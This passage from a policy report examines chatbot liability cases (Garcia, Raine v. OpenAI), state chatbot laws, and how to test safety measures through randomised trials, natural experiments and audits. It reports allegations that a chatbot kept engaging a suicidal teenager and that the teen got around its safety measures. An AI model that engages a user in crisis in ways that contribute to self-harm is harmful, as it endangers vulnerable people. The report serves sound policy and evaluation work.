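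Under the ruling, a developer that rents out a model through an API could be liable if the model itself is defective, because it supplies a component more clearly than Google did. But the court stressed that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs, so a developer that offers every customer the same routine service is less exposed to a claim of aiding and abetting.

The court also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that the companies owed Sewell a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that the judge dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

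Commentators disagree about how much weight the ruling deserves. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks tragic facts and unfamiliar technology "flummoxed" the judge. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a wider move towards judging software by its function and design. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that Google and Character.AI settled in January 2026. As a result, higher courts won't resolve the question in this case, and no jury decided how to divide the blame between the two companies.

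Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his family sued the company for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. OpenAI responded in 2025 that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Radio Royal's *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death* reports that OpenAI accused him of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, using it for "suicide" or "self-harm", and bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

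OpenAI's defence based on its terms of use is a weak way to divide responsibility. A suicidal 16-year-old is among the people least able to prevent the harm, and a crisis protocol exists to help users in exactly the state the terms prohibit. In California, misuse generally defeats a product liability claim only if the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI evidently foresaw this use, since it wrote a rule against it. It also introduced parental controls only after Adam's death, so the rule on parental consent gave his parents little practical control.

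OpenAI has better arguments about knowledge and causation. In its filing, covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI's lawyers also say he repeatedly disguised his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. If he did, the danger was less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight. But more than 100 referrals suggest that the company's software had detected a serious problem, so it is fair to ask why the product did nothing more.

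The case is still pending. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California joined it with eleven other ChatGPT cases and paused all twelve until a coordinating judge could take over (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported this, and Adam's father opposed it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits filed in San Francisco that October, which the lawyers expect to join the same proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026), the group behind them, says one concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

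State governments have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix report that these eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and also of collecting children's data without taking proper steps to identify which users were children. These accusations depend less on what OpenAI knew about any one user, and they resemble the stricter form of the knowledge test, which counts what a company could have found out.

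The extent of that duty to know is also in dispute in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

The most relevant verdict so far concerns addictive design on social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube and awarded her about $6 million in total. The trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps the parties in similar suits estimate what those claims are worth.

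The verdict shows that a jury can treat design as a cause of harm and divide the blame by percentages. It applies less exactly to chatbots, because Meta and YouTube each ran their own platform, whereas a jury in the case of the 15-year-old would have to divide responsibility between the company that ran the app and another that supplied its model. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes preparations for another round of bellwether trials in the social media litigation. Meta separately settled with state attorneys general in August 2026.

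### Industry influence on chatbot laws

The companies that may bear these duties have helped write them. NPR reported in September 2026 that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country and that the technology industry had contributed heavily to many state bills. Some of the bills enacted in 2026 will exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots. Bills in several states, including Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington, largely followed California's SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to industry.

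Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examines similar bills in six states and the wording that decides when children's protections apply. Arizona's bill limited some duties to "an account holder who is a minor", so those duties would not protect a child using a chatbot without an account. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. One critic called such provisions a "technical loophole". Not everyone in the industry supports them either. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, found them problematic on different grounds.

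Help from a company doesn't make a bill bad. Engineers at Google know more than most legislators about what an age check can do. Consumer groups circulate model bills too, including EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026). Legislators have to judge a bill by the effects of its wording. For example, a law that exempts ChatGPT will miss much of the companion use that worries legislators. They can check a draft by listing the five most popular chatbots and the duties each would have to meet.

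### Do these measures shift the burden to families?

Many user-side measures give work to the people they protect. Parents have to link accounts and read alerts, and adult users have to set their own limits and name a trusted contact. Critics object that this lets companies sell a risky product and then blame families for not managing it. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* compares harmful chatbots to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails, and drivers are not expected to test their own airbags.

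The court record gives this objection some support. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued against the failure-to-warn claim partly on the ground that Garcia hadn't alleged that she used parental restrictions or routinely read software warnings. The court rejected the argument, but the case shows how a company might cite an unused setting in its defence.

The best argument for giving parents and users some responsibility is that some risks depend on facts only families know. A mother might know that her son has stopped sleeping and that his grandfather died last week, and a teenager might know whether it is safe to confide in a parent. An operator could learn these things only by collecting far more information about people's private lives, and would often get them wrong. Families also differ in what they want. Ambrose considers the CHATBOT Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, flawed but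 praises it for letting parents set time limits and adjust privacy settings.

There is good reason to give families control, but not to make them responsible for everything that happens when they don't use it. A parent who has never heard of an app can't reasonably be expected to make it safe. SB 1119 handles this fairly well, because its limits stay on when no parent is involved and operators have to promote the controls. A parent who knowingly switches off a limit bears some responsibility for the result, but the operator remains responsible for what only it can fix, such as a broken crisis-line button.

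## Testing whether a measure works

Whoever is responsible for a measure needs to know whether it helps. An operator can find out by comparing users who get the measure with similar users who don't.

Suppose an operator wants to show adults a prompt at 1 a.m. that offers to save the conversation and end the session. A sound test has six steps:

1. State the harm. The operator suspects that late conversations cost people sleep.
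2. Choose an outcome close to that harm, such as minutes slept. Minutes in the app won't do, because someone who closes it may lie awake or open another one.
3. Randomise. When a user is still chatting at 1 a.m., software assigns them by chance to see the prompt or not, and keeps them in that group throughout. The two groups should then be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured.
4. Set the smallest effect worth having before seeing any data. The operator might decide that less than ten extra minutes of sleep doesn't justify the interruption.
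5. Watch for damage. Someone outside the product team should check the results during the trial and have the power to stop it.
6. Publish the plan beforehand and the result afterwards. If an operator checks 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless measure, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant, so readers need to know how many it checked.

A trial large enough to find a benefit can still miss a rare harm. If none of 700 people has a serious bad reaction, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 230.

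Emotional dependence is harder to measure than sleep. Milton and colleagues found that existing scales of AI dependence didn't match what participants said about their own dependence. Besides using a scale, an operator should therefore ask users directly about their dependence and record something concrete, such as how often they see friends.

### Easy numbers that mislead

Operators can count some things at almost no cost, but each of these numbers can improve while users gain nothing.

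| Easy measure | How it can improve without helping anyone | A closer outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Notices displayed | People chat for longer, so more notices come due | Whether users who took the chatbot for a person now know better |
| Share of break prompts dismissed | Users end the session and start another five minutes later | Sleep, or time with other people |
| Crisis referrals issued | The detector raises more false alarms | Whether people in crisis reached help |
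| Trust ratings | Users grow more sceptical but follow the advice anyway | What users decide or do |

The warning-label trial shows the problem with trust ratings, since explicit warnings lowered trust without detectably changing people's willingness to make amends.

A measure can also distort the records an operator uses to judge it. If users start avoiding the words that trigger an alert, the number of flagged conversations will fall even if nobody feels better. Results from the same survey, given to users with and without the measure, are less vulnerable to this distortion.

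### How many people a trial needs

By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist. They also want an 80% chance, called 80% power, of finding one that does. For an outcome on a scale, such as loneliness or minutes of sleep, each group then needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the effect size. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

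If sleep varies between people with a standard deviation of 67 minutes, ten extra minutes is an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, and the trial needs about 700 people per group to detect it. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited that many per group to detect an effect of the same size. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group.

Rare events need far more people. If a measure reduces the share of users who have some problem from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

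n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share as for suicidal planning. To detect a fall from 0.15% to 0.12%, a trial needs about 235,000 people per group. Only about 350 people in one group and 280 in the other would show the problem.

That calculation assumes the operator recognises every case and raises no false alarms. With the detector from the earlier example, which catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, the trial would need about 2.4 million people per group.

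| Question | Effect to detect | People per group | Who could run the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a label change a decision after one conversation? | 0.15 | 700 | Academics |
| Does a daily limit reduce loneliness as much as two weeks without AI? | 0.10 | 1,570 | Academics with a good budget |
| Does a break prompt reduce loneliness slightly? | 0.05 | 6,300 | Operators, or academics with a very large grant |
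| Does a measure cut a rare problem by a fifth? | 0.15% to 0.12% | 235,000 | Operators of large products |
| The same, with the imperfect detector | 0.15% to 0.12% | 2.4 million | The largest operators |

A two-week trial that paid each person $80 would cost about $1 million with two groups of 6,300 people and about $38 million with two groups of 235,000. A large operator could assign that many users to two groups in an ordinary software update.

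Even most operators could not test whether a measure reduces deaths. If 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, roughly the US rate, a trial would need to follow about 2.5 million people per group for a year to detect a 20% reduction. The operator would also have to find out which users had died.

Academics can test whether a measure modestly changes attitudes, decisions or loneliness, but only operators can test its effect on rare events or randomise a feature inside the real product. Operators' logs don't show whether someone slept or saw a friend, however, so the most useful trials need both an operator to assign the measure and follow-up surveys of the users.

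### Reading a null result

As in the warning-label trial, a null result rules out a useful effect only if the whole confidence interval lies below the smallest worthwhile effect. Here are three possible results for the 1 a.m. prompt, where the smallest worthwhile effect is ten minutes.

| People per group | Extra sleep | 95% interval | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 minutes | −11 to +15 | No effect shown, but ten extra minutes is still possible |
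| 700 | 2 minutes | −5 to +9 | No effect shown, and ten extra minutes ruled out |
| 6,300 | 3 minutes | +1 to +5 | A real effect, but too small to be worth having |

The operator can justify dropping the prompt based on the null result from the trial with 700 people per group. The trial with 200 per group is too small to justify either keeping or dropping it. Guingrich and Graziano's null result for a companion chatbot has the same weakness. With 183 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.41 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

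### Why short trials miss heavy users

Most trials recruit paid volunteers, few of whom are heavy users. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, participants spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Most (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot. A three-hour reminder would hardly ever have appeared in that trial, so a null result would not have shown whether the reminder works for the people it is meant for.

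The deactivation trial enrolled regular users, but only those willing to give up AI for two weeks in exchange for pay. Someone who couldn't go that long without a companion would have declined.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) points out that any effects are likely to fall on a small group of users and may disappear in an average over the whole platform. Suppose the 1 a.m. prompt has an effect of 0.15 on the 10% of users who are still chatting at that hour, and none on the rest. The average effect across all users is then 0.015, and a trial that included all of them would need about 70,000 people per group. A trial that randomised only the users who reach 1 a.m. would need about 700 people per group.

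Short trials can also miss effects that take time to appear. In the deactivation trial, people who had given up AI for two weeks reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group, but only at the follow-up two weeks later. Other effects may fade, as when people get used to a prompt and stop reading it. Operators should therefore measure outcomes again after several months, although this is difficult because many volunteers drop out.

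### Withholding a safeguard from a control group

A randomised trial denies the measure to some people, which can seem wrong if the measure is meant to protect them. Withholding it is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, as with break prompts and session limits. An operator that gives an untested measure to everyone is also experimenting on its users, but it learns much less without a control group.

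A British trial of social media limits offers a precedent. Yorkshire & Humber ARC's *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford* describes a plan to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15. One group would use an app that caps daily use for six weeks, while a control group would have no limits. An ethics committee approved the trial in May 2026, according to its entry in a public trial register, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*.

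The Bradford trial randomises groups of pupils rather than individuals. This suits social media because a teenager's friends affect how much they use it, but it reduces statistical power because pupils in the same group tend to resemble one another. People use companion chatbots more privately, so randomising individuals is usually enough.

Interviews can help find problems before a trial starts. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) is a qualitative study of British teenagers who tried restrictions such as a limit of 15 minutes a day. A study like this can show how a limit feels and how people get round it, but not how well it works.

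An operator should not withhold a crisis-line number to test its effect. It can give everyone the number and test an addition, as in the Koko trial. Where the law requires a notice, the operator can test choices the law leaves open, such as whether to use a pop-up or a banner. It can also introduce a new feature to randomly chosen groups over several months, until everyone has it.

Companies often test product changes without asking users. This is hard to defend when the test measures distress rather than clicks. An operator could invite users to join safety trials, require a parent's permission for children, and let participants leave at any time. The families who agree may be more attentive than most, so the results may not apply to other families.

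### State laws as natural experiments

Without a randomised experiment, researchers can sometimes compare states with different laws. From 1 January 2027, Washington will require a reminder every three hours for adults, while Oregon won't. Suppose average weekly chat time then falls from 100 to 92 minutes among adults in Washington and from 100 to 97 in Oregon. The fall in Oregon suggests that chat time in Washington would have fallen by 3 minutes anyway, so the estimated effect of the reminder is a reduction of 5 minutes. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that chat time would otherwise have changed in the same way in both states, which is more believable if it did so in the months before the requirement began.

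Researchers can also make use of different start dates. Eichen and Leong note that most of Adam's Law applies from July 2027, so researchers could compare Californian teenagers with those in Oregon before and after that month. The comparison would show only the law's combined effect, because the one-hour session cap starts at the same time as the defaults for memory and notifications.

The best model for such a study concerns pornography. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans to study age-verification laws in 25 states. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, this is what happened after the restrictions:

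- 50 hours stayed on sites that ignored the laws.
- 30 hours continued on the restricted sites through VPNs.
- 10 hours moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws.
- 10 hours stopped.

A restricted site's own records would have greatly overstated how much people cut back. A site that blocked a state and located visitors by their internet address would have recorded almost no traffic from there, although people gave up only a fifth of the hours they had spent on restricted sites. Brown and colleagues avoided this error by using a panel that recorded where each device was based and every site it visited, apart from private browsing. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, also found people turning to non-compliant sites, but search data can't measure how many hours moved. Chatbot researchers need a similar panel covering many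 apps. They also need data on minors, since Brown and colleagues studied only adults.

Comparing users across states can't show whether a measure works if a company applies the same rule nationwide. If a company shows Washington's reminder to users in Oregon as well, researchers will find no difference between the two states even if the reminder works. They should therefore first check what each app does in each state.

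The number of states matters as well as the number of users. A million users in Washington share schools, weather and local news, so anything else that happens there in January could look like an effect of the law. Twelve states with several different start dates would be much better evidence than one pair of states, but many of the laws take effect together, in January 2027.

When a rule covers a whole country, researchers can compare people just below and just above its age limit. Courtney Barnes and colleagues did this for Australia's social media ban, in a study cited by Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia’s Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*. They surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months into it, according to the site Switzer. More than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, and they used social media about as much as those just over 16.

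That result shows that the ban was not keeping teenagers off social media, so it can't show whether staying off would have helped them. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that adherence fell to about 5%. A study of a chatbot law should measure how many people the law reached, not just record when it took effect.

### What the mandated reports and audits will show

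California will publish data on crisis referrals, but the data won't show whether the referrals help. *Business and Professions Code section 22603*, as published on Public.Law, requires operators to report annually from July 2027 on the number of referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts, and their protocols for stopping the chatbot from engaging with such thoughts. The report may contain nothing else, so it will leave out how many users the product has, how many needed help, and how many got it.

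Without those figures, no one can tell what a rise in referrals means. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 11,335 of a million users. If its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2%, it would flag 21,320. An operator that referred everyone flagged would then report 88% more referrals without reaching any more people in danger. Counts from different companies may not be comparable either, since the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises operators to set their own standard definition of a "referral".

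An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often their chatbots raised the subject. Those figures would have shown more about the chatbots' behaviour, but still not what users did next. The reports required by the final version will mainly expose gross failures, such as a popular app that issued no referrals all year.

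Adam's Law, according to its text on GovBuddy, requires operators to explain in their risk assessments how they evaluated each harm and to justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks. By 2028, they must also test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. These tests could reveal that parental controls are too hard to find, but controls that parents can easily find may still fail to protect children.

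The audits come closest to showing whether a mitigation works, because the auditor must document how each one was tested. But the law doesn't define a good test. An operator could test the chatbot in simulated conversations without ever measuring its effects on children. Much will depend on the standards for auditors under another new law, AB 1405. The journalist Richard Ramos reports that this law will also create a state registry of auditors.

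Operators must publish a high-level summary of each audit, but they don't have to publish their risk assessments, and the full audit report stays confidential even if the attorney general obtains it. The summary could describe a session cap as effective when the auditor has confirmed only that it ends sessions after an hour.

### Access for outside researchers

Outsiders can already use test accounts to check whether a feature operates, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT's parental alerts. But these tests can't show whether a working alert would help a family, because no real teenager is involved.

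Researchers can also ask users to share their records, but when Zhao and colleagues did this, only about half of their participants shared them at the follow-up. Working with an operator gives researchers better data but less independence. Four of Fang's coauthors worked at OpenAI, whose chatbot the trial tested. Their involvement doesn't discredit the trial, which reported unflattering results about heavy use, but a company can decline to take part in future trials.

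In June 2026, Adam's Law would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data and required the attorney general to publish an annual report, according to an Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis. Legislators removed both provisions. Losing them matters, though audit data alone would have been a poor substitute for testing the measures in a trial.

It would be more useful to let independent researchers analyse an operator's randomised tests on the operator's own secure servers. Only totals for each group would need to leave those servers, so nobody's conversations would become public. The operator could check the results for private information but not block their publication. Legislators could start by requiring only that operators who test a mandated measure on their users publish the plan, the size of each group and the result.
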